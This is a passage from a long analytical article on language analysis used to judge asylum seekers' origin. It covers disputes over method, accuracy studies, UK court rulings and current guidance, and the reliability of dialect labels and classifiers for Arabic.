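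In the reports Matras read, the alternative for Arabic speakers was always Cairo. For Kurmanji speakers, with one exception, it was south-eastern Kurmanji, which the Home Office took to mean Iraq. He suspects Verified chose these for convenience, since it could then reuse the same features and references in every report.

He also could not work out how the company got from the individual features to its conclusion. These are the results for an applicant who said he was from Qamishli:

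| Hypothesis | Features consistent with it | Examples consistent with it | Verified's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's account (north-eastern Syria) | 13 of 23 | 24 of 45 | Most likely inconsistent |
| Alternative (south-eastern Kurmanji) | 10 of 17 | 24 of 35 | Most likely consistent |

More than half of the evidence fitted the applicant's account. The alternative did better on the count of examples, but the rows are not comparable, because Verified left some features out of the second test and added examples of others that favoured the alternative. Counting is also a poor method, because one form used only in Egypt is better evidence than ten used everywhere. The reports did not explain how much weight each feature carried.

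Matras mainly objects that the two hypotheses leave no room for people who have lived in more than one place. At least five of the Arabic speakers said they had left Syria at 14 or younger and then lived in Egypt for several years. One had moved there from Aleppo at 13. He stressed the word for "school" sometimes in the Syrian way (*mádrasa*) and sometimes in the Egyptian way (*madrása*). He mostly used the Syrian *j* but occasionally the Egyptian *g*. This is roughly how one would expect someone with his history to speak, but Verified had to choose between Syria and Egypt, and it chose Egypt. Moves within Syria caused similar problems. When an applicant's family had moved to Qamishli from Derik, on the Iraqi border, Verified attributed the applicant's Derik features to the neighbouring dialects of Iraq.

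Matras prefers what he calls an inductive method. The analyst takes the features in the recording and finds out where people use each of them. *Miš* for "not", for example, occurs in Egypt, North Africa and the southern Levant, including Palestine. If the same speaker also says *g* where Palestinians say *j*, the analyst can rule out Palestine, and Egypt becomes likely. The combination is the evidence, and more examples of *miš* would not strengthen it. The analyst then asks whether the combination fits everything the applicant has said about where she has lived.

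### The reply to Matras

Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, reject much of this. Neither side is detached, since Matras has written many reports for applicants and Cambier-Langeveld has defended origin analysis on behalf of a government agency. The three could not check Matras's cases, so their reply concerns method. He declined to share the data, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations, and the Home Office did not release it either.

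Matras's critics doubt that Verified decides in advance which alternative origin to test. The company says it first tests the applicant's claim and forms a second hypothesis, based on the analyst's impression of the speaker's background, only if that claim fails. Matras's sample gives some reason to doubt that this happened in practice. He heard distinctively Egyptian forms in only 11 of the 25 Arabic recordings, yet Verified tested for Cairo in all 25. If its analysts had been following their impressions, they would probably have proposed Lebanon, Jordan or Iraq in some of the other 14 reports. This evidence depends on what Matras heard in recordings that his critics could not obtain.

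Their strongest argument is that evidence has no measurable strength until someone compares two explanations of it. Forensic scientists do this with a likelihood ratio:

P(E | H<sub>1</sub>) / P(E | H<sub>2</sub>)

Here E is the evidence, H<sub>1</sub> the applicant's account and H<sub>2</sub> an alternative. In both Syria and Iraq, *mū* means "not" before a noun or adjective. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of Syrians and 80 per cent of Iraqis would use it in an interview, but only 2 per cent of Egyptians. If an applicant says *mū*, her speech is consistent with a Syrian origin. The ratio is 80/2, or 40, if the alternative is that she is Egyptian, which is strong support for a Syrian origin, but it is 80/80, or 1, if the alternative is that she is Iraqi, which is no support.

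Hoskin and colleagues think that Matras considers only the applicant's own explanation and so risks confirmation bias. They make a similar criticism of Verified, which tests an alternative only after it has rejected the applicant's account. In their view, even a favourable report should compare the account with the possibility that it is false. They also don't accept that Matras's method is inductive. They consider it deductive because, after collecting features, he tests them against the applicant's story. They think deduction is appropriate because the task is to verify a specific claim. An open search for a person's origin is a different and usually harder task.

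Hoskin and colleagues also object to using an applicant's whole life story as the hypothesis, because she may have shaped it to fit the evidence. In one Dutch case, a woman said that she was an Assyrian Christian, had lived in Syria for 45 years and spoke only Kurmanji. The government's analyst could not place her Kurmanji in Syria, heard non-native features and suggested that she might be from Turkey. A second expert then received a letter adding that she might have spoken Assyrian as a child, and concluded that her speech fitted both Syria and "her own narrative" of having learned Kurmanji as a second language. Her original statements had not included that claim. Hoskin and colleagues do not know who added it, but they write that claims about stays in refugee camps, grandparents from elsewhere and foreign television regularly appear after an unfavourable report.

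Ateek and Rasinger (2018), in *Syrian or non-Syrian?*, give some support to this worry. The refugees and lawyers they interviewed in Britain described people practising for the questions they expected. But people telling the truth also have reason to practise when so much depends on the result.

Hoskin and colleagues argue that the effect of later moves on a person's speech is almost impossible to test. The changes people make to match the speech around them are usually temporary and differ between speakers, linguistic features and situations. Measuring how two years in Egypt affect a Syrian teenager's speech would require recordings of many similar teenagers before and after such a stay, and these are unlikely to exist. They want analysts to test only the main place where the applicant was first socialised, and to let the authorities judge whether the rest of the story is credible.

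They also want every expert to use a fixed scale of conclusions. One expert who gave second opinions in Dutch cases had used phrases such as "I am absolutely sure" and had confirmed that speakers came from particular villages.

### Who should do the listening?

The two camps also disagree about the role of native speakers in the analysis. The Language and National Origin Group wrote that speaking a language does not qualify someone to analyse it, just as a good tennis player may be unable to explain which muscles she uses. It wanted only linguists with expertise in the language concerned to make the judgement. Others reply that native speakers notice fine details of sound and melody that a trained outsider would miss.

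In a 2009 position included in its *Resolutions*, the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics (IAFPA) recognised contributions from two groups: linguists who guide and supervise trained native speakers, and linguists with in-depth research knowledge of the language. IAFPA said that being a native speaker, linguist or specialist does not in itself qualify someone to do the analysis. The work is forensic and needs further skills, so the association recommended specific training and testing. It also wanted the conclusion to reflect the analysts' strengths and weaknesses.

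Verified claims to follow this resolution. Matras quotes it as referring to "educated" native speakers, though the association's published text has "trained". He says he knows of nobody who denies the value of native speakers, but he asks whether anyone competent checks their judgements. Fourteen people wrote the 50 reports, and none of them knew Arabic or Kurdish. Verified's native speakers had no degrees in linguistics, and often the same Syrian assessed both languages for applicants from all over the country. In the border village case, Sprakab's native speaker came from Armenia and had never been to Syria.

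These arrangements fall short of what either side recommends. A supervisor who does not know the language can check that a report is complete and well argued, but cannot independently tell whether *xarin* is unusual in Qamishli. A professor of Arabic may be a poor forensic analyst if she has never compared rival explanations or stated how strong her evidence is. Experiments can test whether native speakers or linguists judge more accurately.

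### Where each argument holds

Both camps think that speech can be useful evidence of where a person was socialised, that the authorities should decide what follows from it, and that the applicant's history matters to some degree. Hoskin and colleagues agree that age at departure, the parents' dialect and the interview setting can influence speech, but advise caution about accepting these explanations. Both camps also complain about the price of reports. By Matras's figures, the Home Office paid about £1.2 million for 4,760 reports, or roughly £252 each. Hoskin and colleagues want the price to at least double.

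The disagreement matters least for people who lived in one place until adulthood and left recently, if the plausible alternative is a place with a clearly different dialect. Matras compared about a hundred phrases from an applicant who said he was from Daraa, in southern Syria, with recordings from Daraa and Egypt. The applicant said *jūʕān* for "hungry", as in Daraa, while the Egyptian sample had *gaʕān*, and the other phrases followed much the same pattern. Matras compared the claim with an alternative, as his critics ask. His database had only a few speakers from each place, which limits the comparison, but the result is hard to explain if the man was from Cairo.

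For people with mixed histories, Matras is right about Verified's hypotheses, and his critics are also right that the analyst needs at least two. The likelihood ratio doesn't have to compare "Syrian" with "Egyptian". H<sub>1</sub> could be "grew up in Aleppo until 13, then lived in Egypt" and H<sub>2</sub> could be "grew up in Cairo and has practised sounding Syrian". Both predict a mixture of features, so the analyst has to look for details that are more likely under one than the other.

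Matras lists some possible signs of imitation. A speaker may use *mū* before a verb, where both Syrians and Egyptians say *mā*, invent a hybrid of a Syrian and an Egyptian phrase, or sound more Syrian in a recording made several years after an earlier one. But a real Syrian who has lived in Egypt, and is anxious to sound Syrian, might make some of the same mistakes. Matras heard *mū* before verbs from a 17-year-old who said he had left a village near Damascus at 13, spent two years in Egypt and now shared a flat with an Egyptian. The boy also said the Egyptian *tegīb* ("you bring") and immediately corrected it to the Syrian *tejīb*. Matras thought nerves could explain such slips as well as deceit could.

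Testing only the first place of socialisation does not avoid this difficulty. To decide whether that boy first learned to speak in Syria or Egypt, an analyst has to judge which features of his speech came first and how the later years changed it. Matras suggests that word stress may be harder to suppress than vocabulary and so may reveal the earlier dialect, but he notes a lack of research on which features Arabic speakers notice. Without that research, an analyst might describe every feature of the recording correctly and still be unable to tell the two histories apart.

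## How often are human origin analysts right, and how would anyone know?

An origin analyst can wrongly reject someone who told the truth about where they grew up or wrongly accept someone who lied. To find out how often each happens, researchers need speakers whose background they know from a source other than the analysis, and few studies have had them. Hoskin (2022) finds it remarkable how little experimental work bears directly on origin analysis, given how much people argue about it.

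### Experiments with known speakers

Kim Wilson ran the first such experiment for a master's dissertation in 2009 and published revised results with Paul Foulkes in 2011. She discusses it in a later thesis, *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO): An Investigative Study* (Wilson, 2016). Forty-two listeners heard seven people speaking English, five from Ghana and two from Nigeria, and judged whether each was speaking Ghanaian English. The listeners were Ghanaians without linguistic training, British linguistics students, phoneticians, and professional origin analysts. All except the Ghanaians received a three-page description of the sounds of Ghanaian English.

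The Ghanaians were right 86 per cent of the time and the working analysts 50 per cent. When Foulkes and Wilson left out the "unsure" answers, the phoneticians scored 81 per cent, the students 68 and the analysts 55. The gap between the Ghanaians and the phoneticians was not statistically significant.

The analysts did even worse than these figures suggest, because five of the seven voices were Ghanaian and a listener who said "Ghanaian" every time would have scored 71 per cent. The results don't show that half of all asylum reports are wrong, because the analysts heard short clips of a variety in which none of them had expertise, and some normally work with a native speaker, whom they could not consult here. At least one commented on intonation instead of individual vowels and consonants.

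All the groups were more likely to accept a Nigerian as Ghanaian than to reject a Ghanaian, and the analysts showed this tendency most strongly. If that carried over to asylum work, errors would tend to favour applicants. But an asylum analyst usually knows that an official already doubts the person's story, which may make the analyst more likely to reject the claimed origin.

Wilson also found no significant link between how confident listeners were and how often they were right. The Ghanaians were by far the most likely to choose the highest confidence level. The groups also misjudged different speakers. One speaker was misjudged by 44 per cent of the Ghanaians and 10 per cent of the academics, and another by 11 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Wilson suspects that the two groups listened for different things, in which case a native speaker and a linguist working together might do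 better than either alone.

Gombe (2021), in *A Comparative Phonological Analysis of Varieties of English Spoken by Native Speakers*, ran a larger test on the English of Nigerians whose first language is Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri or Yoruba. The listeners were 80 Nigerians without linguistic training, 25 Nigerian linguists and 13 phoneticians based in Britain. The Nigerians, linguists or not, were significantly better at recognising speakers of their own accent group. The phoneticians did well on Yoruba speakers, who tend to drop *h* or add it where it doesn't belong, so outsiders may be more reliable when an accent has conspicuous markers.

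Two other studies support the same conclusion. *LADO as forensic speaker profiling* (Foulkes, French and Wilson, 2019) reports that in Hedegard's (2015) study of Japanese accents, native speakers did at least as well as linguists who specialised in Japanese. According to Gombe's summary, Bennett (2016) trained people with little or no knowledge of Arabic or Turkish to distinguish Arabic dialects from one another and from Turkish. Those who both heard recordings and read about the differences did best, but earlier linguistic training in other foreign languages gave no advantage. This last result is a reason to doubt how much a supervisor who knows no Arabic can add to an analysis of Arabic.

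These experiments support the use of native speakers, but they don't give an error rate for asylum reports. Wilson's and Gombe's speakers were volunteers with no reason to disguise their speech, and the listeners had far less material to judge from than an analyst with a 20-minute interview.

### Eight cases from the Netherlands

In 2007 the Dutch parliament granted an amnesty to a group of rejected asylum seekers, which allowed something closer to a test of real casework. Some of these people could now give their real identities even if they had claimed different ones before. The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND) then checked 124 of its old language analyses against what these people said.

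In 2010 Cambier-Langeveld, a linguist at the IND, published eight of the cases, all of which had a second report by an outside expert. The IND's analyses came from native speakers working under a linguist. Wilson summarises the results:

| Claimed origin | Origin given after the amnesty | IND's analysis | Outside expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Plausibly Sudan |
| Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
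| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Impossible to determine |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Possibly Nigeria | Likely Sierra Leone |
| Saudi Arabia | Jordan | Definitely Iraq | Possibly Saudi Arabia |
| Azerbaijan | Armenia | Definitely Armenia | Hardly any doubt: Azerbaijan |

The IND correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight cases, while the outside experts rejected it in only one. Wilson counts their other seven reports as incorrect, though in two of them the expert said only that it was impossible to tell. The outside expert who got it right was the only one who spoke the language natively.

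The IND did less well at saying where people actually came from. It named the right country in six cases and no country in one. In another, it concluded that a man from Jordan was "definitely" from Iraq. Such a mistake could be serious if a government used the report to decide where to send him.

Maaike Verrips, whose company De Taalstudio arranged second reports for Dutch applicants, objected that all eight people had made false claims and that the IND had caught every one. An analyst who rejected everybody would also have scored eight out of eight, so these cases don't show how often the IND rejected people who were telling the truth. The full set of 124 cases included genuine claims and could provide more evidence about that. Verrips also thought three of the comparisons were unfair, because in two the experts had worked from different recordings and in the third the outside expert had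 too little time.

The correct answers came from the applicants. Cambier-Langeveld considered them clear beyond reasonable doubt, and Wilson agrees that most people had little reason to lie by then, except perhaps from distrust of the Dutch government or fear of deportation. It is unclear whether anyone investigated further. If the answers are right, some experts who wrote for applicants were far too ready to believe them.

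### Why asylum files seldom contain the answer

The amnesty made it possible to test analysts' accuracy because it removed much of the penalty for admitting a false claim. Ordinarily, someone who wins asylum keeps the identity they gave, and nobody has much reason to check it. Someone who loses may stay, travel to another country or go home, and the analyst is unlikely to learn which country's passport they hold.

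A refusal doesn't show that the analyst was right, because the official has usually read the analyst's report before refusing. If an analyst wrongly places a Syrian in Iraq and the official refuses her for that reason, the file will show that the two agreed. Counting such agreements as correct would make even a useless method look accurate.

Appeal outcomes don't settle whether the analyst was right either. British judges require an applicant to prove her nationality only to a standard lower than the balance of probabilities, so a judge can accept that she is Syrian while thinking it quite possible that she isn't. The outcome may also depend on which expert explained their reasoning better, and an appeal may fail only because the applicant had little evidence.

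Criminal investigations sometimes reveal where a speaker came from, independently of the voice analysis. Foulkes and colleagues describe two such cases. In the 1970s a hoaxer sent West Yorkshire Police a tape about a series of murders, and the dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed his voice in the northern suburbs of Sunderland. Police arrested the hoaxer in 2005, and he had lived within two miles of that area. In the other case, a man had entered Britain on a false passport as "Lord Buckingham". Phoneticians concluded that he was most likely American, and a few days later his sister in Florida recognised his photograph.

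In the second case, a large team of experienced linguists, all native speakers, found it extremely difficult to agree, even though British and American English are the best-documented varieties in the world. Practitioners also chose to publish these two successes, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such work fails.

### What the Home Office measured

British officials commissioned more than 2,000 language analyses between 2006 and March 2010. The Home Office's *Language analysis testing of asylum applicants* (2011) assessed what they achieved by comparing tested and untested applicants in two six-month periods, April to September 2008 and the same months of 2009. Officials tested 487 people in the first period and 555 in the second, around 5 per cent of asylum applicants. Of these 1,042 people, 607 said they were Somali. A typical suspicion was that a Kenyan who spoke Bajuni, which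 is spoken in both countries, was claiming to be from Somalia.

The evaluation found that testing was associated with a change in application outcomes and took this to suggest that the tests detected abusive claims. The published version blacks out the direction and size of the change. But even a large rise in refusals would not show that the tests were accurate, because officials used the test results to decide applications. The evaluation also urges caution because officials did not randomly choose whom to test and applicants had to consent.

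Tested applicants were not significantly more or less likely than others to win on appeal. The Home Office thought this might change, because judges had given the analyses little weight until a favourable ruling in September 2010. A fall in successful appeals after that date would have shown that judges trusted the reports, but not whether the reports were right.

On accuracy, the evaluation cites Singler's conclusion that "the system is reliable". But Singler was judging the Swiss system, and called it reliable only on condition that its evaluators were linguists who knew the language. Britain was using Sprakab, whose analysts interviewed applicants by telephone for 20 to 30 minutes and sent a preliminary result within 15 minutes. A second linguist reviewed the recording only if the country of origin was in doubt.

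### The courts

In September 2010 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the lower immigration tribunal, held in *RB (Somalia)* that Sprakab's reports deserved considerable weight because of the company's data and process. Anyone who disputed a report had to answer its particular findings, though the tribunal accepted that the reports could be wrong. Both sides were to have the recordings, and Sprakab's analysts could remain anonymous. A careful process is some reason to trust a report, but it does not show how often such reports are wrong.

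The Supreme Court criticised this guidance in 2014, in *MN and KY*. According to the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2025-002839* (2026), the Supreme Court objected to the idea that a court needed little more to support the conclusion of a reasoned analysis that had reached near certainty. It was also troubled that Sprakab's analysts had commented on applicants' knowledge of their home country without showing any expertise in that country.

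Later judges often criticised individual reports harshly. Matras collected passages from 22 rulings made between 2015 and 2022 in *Extracts from Tribunal Decisions*. In December 2018 one judge gave limited weight to a report by Verified on an Arabic speaker, because its author knew no Arabic and neither of her two analysts was assessing their own dialect. In April 2019 another judge asked why a report favoured northern Iraq as the speaker's origin when as much of the speech fitted Syria. In December 2021 a third found that Verified had compared the speech of a man from Al-Hasaka, in north-eastern Syria, with research on the Kurdish spoken in southern Turkey.

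Matras was the applicants' expert in these cases and chose the extracts, so the extracts can't show how often judges rejected Verified's or Sprakab's work. They also don't prove where the applicants came from. They do show that some of the reports contained basic faults that the Home Office had not noticed or had not thought important. In one 2019 case, the Home Office eventually accepted Matras's report as authoritative and said it would grant the man refugee status.

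### The question in the current guidance

The 21 August version of the Home Office's *Language analysis* (2026) tells officials that experts will give them a conclusion about a person's "place of linguistic origin". Officials may order an analysis only if they have specific reasons to doubt the claimed origin and a senior caseworker agrees. The analyst rates how likely it is that the person's speech fits the claimed community, on a five-point scale from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". She considers another community only if that rating is unfavourable. Hoskin and colleagues criticised the same sequence in Verified's reports.

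According to the guidance, the results mainly help establish nationality, and a report can provide "strong evidence of the nationality or national origin claimed". This treats speech as direct evidence of nationality, skipping the separate question of where the person grew up. Under the guidance, officials may not decide a claim on the report alone, and the weight they give it depends on its conclusion and reasoning. If confidence is as poor a guide to accuracy as it was in Wilson's experiment, officials should give more weight to the reasoning than to a verdict such as "highly unlikely".

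The August revision changed only the booking form. The update history for UK Visas and Immigration's *Language analysis: caseworker guidance* lists two changes in 2025 that mattered more. In April, The Big Word became the supplier, so even the limited evidence about Sprakab and Verified may not apply to today's reports. In October, the Home Office stopped asking applicants for their consent. It cannot force anyone to take part, but it may hold a refusal against an applicant who has no reasonable explanation for refusing.

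### A Kurd from Syria or from Duhok?

On 24 July 2026 the Upper Tribunal ruled on a case with unusually strong dialect evidence. A man the judgment calls NI arrived in Britain in June 2013 and said he was a Syrian Kurd who had always lived in Jawadiyah, in north-east Syria. Sprakab analysed his speech for the Home Office that July and concluded with a very high degree of certainty that he was from Iraq. In 2022 his own lawyers commissioned a report from Kawa Morad, who has a doctorate in Kurdish studies. Morad also concluded, "with a high degree of certainty", that he was from Iraq.

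Both experts identified his dialect as Bahdini. Morad classes it as south-eastern Kurmanji and places it in Duhok province and the north-west of neighbouring Erbil, whereas Kurds in the part of Syria NI claimed to come from speak southern Kurmanji. Sprakab also noted influences from Sorani, which is common in Iraq.

Agreement between two experts is stronger evidence when they work for opposite sides. Sprakab's analyst and Morad also had complementary backgrounds. The analyst was born in Mosul and had lived in Duhok, while Morad is a native Kurdish speaker of Syrian origin who has interviewed Syrian refugees in Iraq.

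The timing also helped, because Sprakab tested NI within about a month of his arrival. In Bristol he has a close friend from Iraqi Kurdistan, with whom he speaks a mixture of Sorani and Bahdini. Years of such company could change anyone's speech, but a month was too short for it to have much effect.

Most importantly, NI gave no history that would explain his dialect. He never said he was born in Iraq or had spent part of his childhood there. He asked for his asylum interview in Sorani. He said his whole family and everyone in his area spoke it, which contradicts what both experts reported about Syria. Unlike the applicants in Matras's study who had lived in two countries, he gave the experts no reason to expect mixed features.

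NI produced an identity certificate from Al-Malikiyah, a town that Kurds call Derik. According to Matras, Verified had mistaken local features in this corner of Syria for those of neighbouring Iraqi dialects. A few shared features would therefore be weak evidence of origin, although the Sorani influence is harder to explain as border speech. The judge, Rebecca Owens, was not persuaded that the certificate was genuine. Nobody had explained how an uncle in Turkey obtained it, and the only confirmation was a researcher's report of a conversation with a Syrian official.

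The first language report may also have counted twice. The Home Office relied on it when it refused NI in 2013, and a judge then found that he was not Syrian. Under British case law that finding was the starting point in 2026, when Owens considered the report again alongside Morad's. She also took NI's poor knowledge of Syria as a sign that he was not from there. His lawyer attributed the poor knowledge to mental illness, but Owens found that the illness had been much less severe in 2013.

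Owens had to decide whether NI had shown, to the lower standard of proof, that he was Syrian, and whether the Home Office had shown, on the balance of probabilities, that he was Iraqi. Owens found against NI on both. The dialect bears more directly on the first question, because it is hard to reconcile with a life spent entirely in Jawadiyah. Someone who grew up near Duhok is probably Iraqi, but could be Syrian through his father. NI never suggested this, and still says that he is a Syrian from Syria. No Iraqi document has turned up to confirm the finding, so even this analysis can't be counted as proved correct.

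By the time of the hearing, NI's lawyer had conceded that, after the changes in Syria, NI was not at risk of the forced conscription he had said he feared, so his nationality no longer decided whether he would face persecution there. His nationality still mattered because Owens had to know which country he would return to before she could consider whether he would find medical treatment, identity papers and relatives to look after him.

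## Are the dialect labels themselves sound?

Both experts in NI's case knew the dialects they were comparing from years spent among speakers, whereas a classifier learns only from labelled recordings. If many labels are wrong, or if a label is only one of several correct answers, the classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it makes even the first inference, from recording to dialect. Outsiders cannot inspect BAMF's collection, but researchers have closely examined the public collections of Arabic.

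### Where labels come from

*Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (Keleg and Magdy, 2023) reviews more than two dozen collections of written Arabic and identifies four main ways of labelling them: location, annotators, word lists and translation. Collections of speech also use locations and annotators, and some rely on what speakers report about themselves.

| Source of the label | Assumption | How it can fail |
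|---|---|---|
| Location of an account, or country of a broadcast channel | People there use the local dialect | An Egyptian living in Kuwait writes Egyptian Arabic |
| Speaker's own report | All speakers draw the lines between dialects in the same place | Two neighbours give the same speech different names |
| Annotator's judgement | The annotator knows every dialect on the list | Annotators claim too many sentences for their own dialect |
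| List of typical words | Each word belongs to one dialect | Another dialect uses the word too |
| Translation into a named dialect | Each dialect produces a different sentence | Several dialects produce the same sentence |

Some collections of tweets include only people who tweeted from the same province for ten months. This excludes tourists, but not an Egyptian who has settled in Kuwait.

Labels based on location can be very inaccurate. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023), in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*, collected YouTube videos by searching for the names of Arab cities, and used the country as a provisional label. A native speaker then listened to about 100 clips labelled Emirati, Jordanian, Moroccan or Sudanese, and about 75 per cent did not match their label. This sample was not typical, because it included only clips for which a trained model's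 prediction differed from the label. But the predictions differed from the labels for nearly three quarters of all the Arabic clips. If the sample was representative of those clips, more than half the labels in the collection were wrong.

BAMF's material may be better than this. Its main supplier, the Linguistic Data Consortium, distributes recorded telephone conversations in Egyptian, Gulf and Iraqi Arabic. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026), in *Arab Voices*, analysed the transcripts of 28 Arabic speech collections and found that these conversations were largely in dialect. Broadcast news was mostly in Standard Arabic, the formal language of newspapers and official documents, which does not indicate a speaker's country.

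Even correct labels don't always mean the same thing. According to *Arab Voices*, some collections divide Arabic by country, some by broad region and others by the codes of an international standard that lists 28 varieties. A location label may refer to the speaker's home or only to the place of the recording. The researchers left recordings labelled "Maghrebi" out of their benchmark because the term could refer to more than one variety, but DIAS uses it as a single label.

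Sometimes the boundaries between dialect labels depend on which recordings are available. For *Voxlect* (2025), Feng, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers for dialects and regional languages in 11 language groups. Their German labels include a separate class for North Rhine-Westphalia because one collection had so many recordings from there. They merged Beijing and north-eastern Mandarin with Standard Mandarin, partly because they had too few samples of either.

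### Sentences that fit several dialects

Most collections give each sentence or recording exactly one label, which makes sense only if it belongs to one dialect. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025) tested that assumption in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, using 978 tweets in dialectal Arabic. Thirty-three annotators, three from each of 11 countries, judged whether someone from their own country could have written each tweet. A tweet counted as valid in a country if at least two of that country's three annotators accepted it. The researchers then grouped the countries into five regions: the Levant, the Gulf including Iraq, the Nile Basin, the Maghreb, and Yemen.

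They found that 544 of the 978 tweets, or 56 per cent, were valid in more than one region, and 116, about 12 per cent, in all five. The overlap was particularly large for the Levant, where 629 were valid. Only 11 were valid in Yemen alone. Adding a Yemeni label to DIAS might therefore do little to help Yemeni applicants, unless pronunciation separates the dialects better than writing does.

Longer tweets tended to be valid in fewer countries, but the correlation was only −0.28. The correlation between the number of countries and how far the tweet departed from Standard Arabic was stronger, at −0.52. If speech behaves similarly, two minutes of careful, formal Arabic from a nervous applicant may reveal less than a shorter stretch of relaxed talk.

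Lists of typical words did badly too. Of the 60 tweets that contained a word from one published list of Egyptian expressions, only 36 were valid in Egypt, and 21 of those were valid in Egypt alone. One listed word, *ḥadd*, means "someone" in Egypt but "limit" in Standard Arabic, so it also turns up in tweets from Tunisia.

This overlap affects how researchers should read a classifier's accuracy. Suppose that 40 per cent of the sentences in a test are valid in two dialects, but each has only one label. Even a model that knew both dialects perfectly could only guess which of the two labels a sentence had. It would get about half of these sentences wrong and score 80 per cent. Keleg and Magdy give a general formula for the highest accuracy to expect:

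A<sub>max</sub> = P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub>/2 + P<sub>3</sub>/3 + … + P<sub>N</sub>/N

P<sub>n</sub> is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly n dialects, and N is the number of dialects. If each of the 978 tweets had one regional label, picked at random from the valid ones, the formula would give a maximum between 58 and 69 per cent.

Keleg and Magdy also checked the errors of a model that sorted tweets into 18 countries and matched the label 51 per cent of the time. Seven native speakers of different dialects examined 490 of its supposed errors and accepted 325, or 66 per cent, as valid in the dialect the model had chosen. For Syrian Arabic, they accepted 37 out of 47. These shares may be somewhat too high, because only one person judged each tweet and annotators tend to over-identify their own dialect. The later study guards against this better by using majority votes.

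So a classifier can be better than its score suggests, which is some defence of DIAS, but this doesn't make a single answer more useful to an official. If an applicant's speech would be equally normal in Damascus and in Kuwait, a report of "Levantine" is correct but omits that the speech is also normal in the Gulf, which the official needs to know. The percentages in a DIAS report don't solve this problem if they add up to 100, as they do in the published example, because 50 per cent Levantine and 50 per cent Gulf could mean either that the speech fits both dialects or that the software cannot tell which one it is.

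Keleg and Magdy propose asking a separate yes-or-no question for each dialect, but models that can give several answers also have problems. *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) compares several models on 200 sentences in the dialect of Doha, the capital of Qatar. An earlier model of this type labelled 199 sentences as Qatari, but also labelled 194 as Libyan. The new model's most frequent labels were Saudi, Kuwaiti and Bahraini, which are much more plausible.

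### What pronunciation may add

All these findings about overlap concern written Arabic, which hides many of the differences that distinguish dialects in speech. The Syrian *j* and the Egyptian *g* that Matras heard in his recordings are written with the same letter in Arabic script. The script also doesn't show which syllable of "school" a speaker stresses. A tweet that could come from either Aleppo or Cairo might be easy to place if its writer read it aloud.

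The dialects should therefore be easier to tell apart in speech than in text, but it isn't clear how much easier. Keleg and colleagues think their findings could apply to speech, but they did not test this. An equivalent experiment would ask annotators from many countries to listen to the same recordings and say whether each speaker could come from the annotator's country.

### Recordings from unfamiliar sources

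For speech, the best evidence comes from tests on recordings unlike the training data (out-of-domain tests). Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) report in *NADI 2026* on a competition in identifying spoken Arabic dialects. The organisers trained a baseline model on part of ADI-20, a collection drawn mainly from YouTube that covers 19 countries' dialects and Standard Arabic. Its accuracy fell from 81.19 per cent on recordings from the same collection to 28.70 per cent on newly collected ones. The best system from the twelve competing teams reached 56.15 per cent.

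The new recordings covered 18 city dialects in six countries. The organisers did not reveal which countries, so that teams could not improve their scores by excluding the other labels. A system had to choose among all 20 labels, so random guessing would have been right about 5 per cent of the time. The organisers later wrote that the task may have been too difficult, and suggested telling future teams which dialects to expect.

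Other researchers have found similar falls. In *ADI-20*, Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model on television dramas. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of a dialect's recordings that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that dialect.

| Study | Labels | Measure | Familiar sources | Unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed | 17 countries, merged into 4 regions for the unfamiliar source | F1 | 92.1 | 80.4 (Al Jazeera) |
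| Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed | 17 countries and Standard Arabic | F1 | 89.4 | 5.1 (television dramas) |
| Elleuch and colleagues | 19 countries and Standard Arabic | F1 | 94.8 | 62.7 (television dramas) |
| *NADI 2026*, baseline | 19 countries and Standard Arabic | Accuracy | 81.2 | 28.7 (new recordings from 18 cities) |

A model can fail in this way because it has partly learned to recognise the source of a recording. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed added Standard Arabic, mostly from television, to a training set of dialect speech from YouTube, then tested the resulting model on dialect speech from Al Jazeera. Its F1 score was 37, compared with 80 for a model trained without the added material. They think the model had probably come to treat the sound of a television broadcast as a sign of Standard Arabic. This would have happened even if every training label had been correct.

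None of these figures is an estimate of how often DIAS is wrong. DIAS has only five Arabic labels, three of which cover whole regions. Mistaking a Jordanian for a Syrian counts as an error in the NADI test, but DIAS labels both "Levantine". The closest comparison in the table is the 80.4 for four broad regions. DIAS also gets at least two minutes of speech, whereas ADI-20's training clips last 30 seconds or less. And BAMF has trained its Arabic models partly on its own recordings, which should resemble the ones DIAS has to classify.

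DIAS may be at a disadvantage because, according to Beck, it uses i-vectors, an older technique. On the test with 17 countries, an i-vector system had an F1 score of 60.6, while the best neural network reached 94.9.

The effect of unfamiliar recordings does carry over to DIAS. Its official rates of 80 to 87 per cent for Arabic apply to applicants only if the test recordings involved similar telephone lines, speaking tasks and speakers. The experts' check of actual cases in 2018 was the right kind of test, but the government gave no figures for it.

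### Errors between neighbours

Classifiers tend to confuse dialects from neighbouring regions. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the most frequent confusion in Mandarin was between the Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu dialects, at 21.3 per cent. In Spanish, the model often mistook Caribbean and Central American speech for the dialects of the Andes and the Pacific coast, but seldom confused European with Latin American Spanish. In Arabic, Elleuch and colleagues' models frequently mistook Jordanian for Lebanese, Palestinian or Syrian, and Bahraini for Emirati or Qatari.

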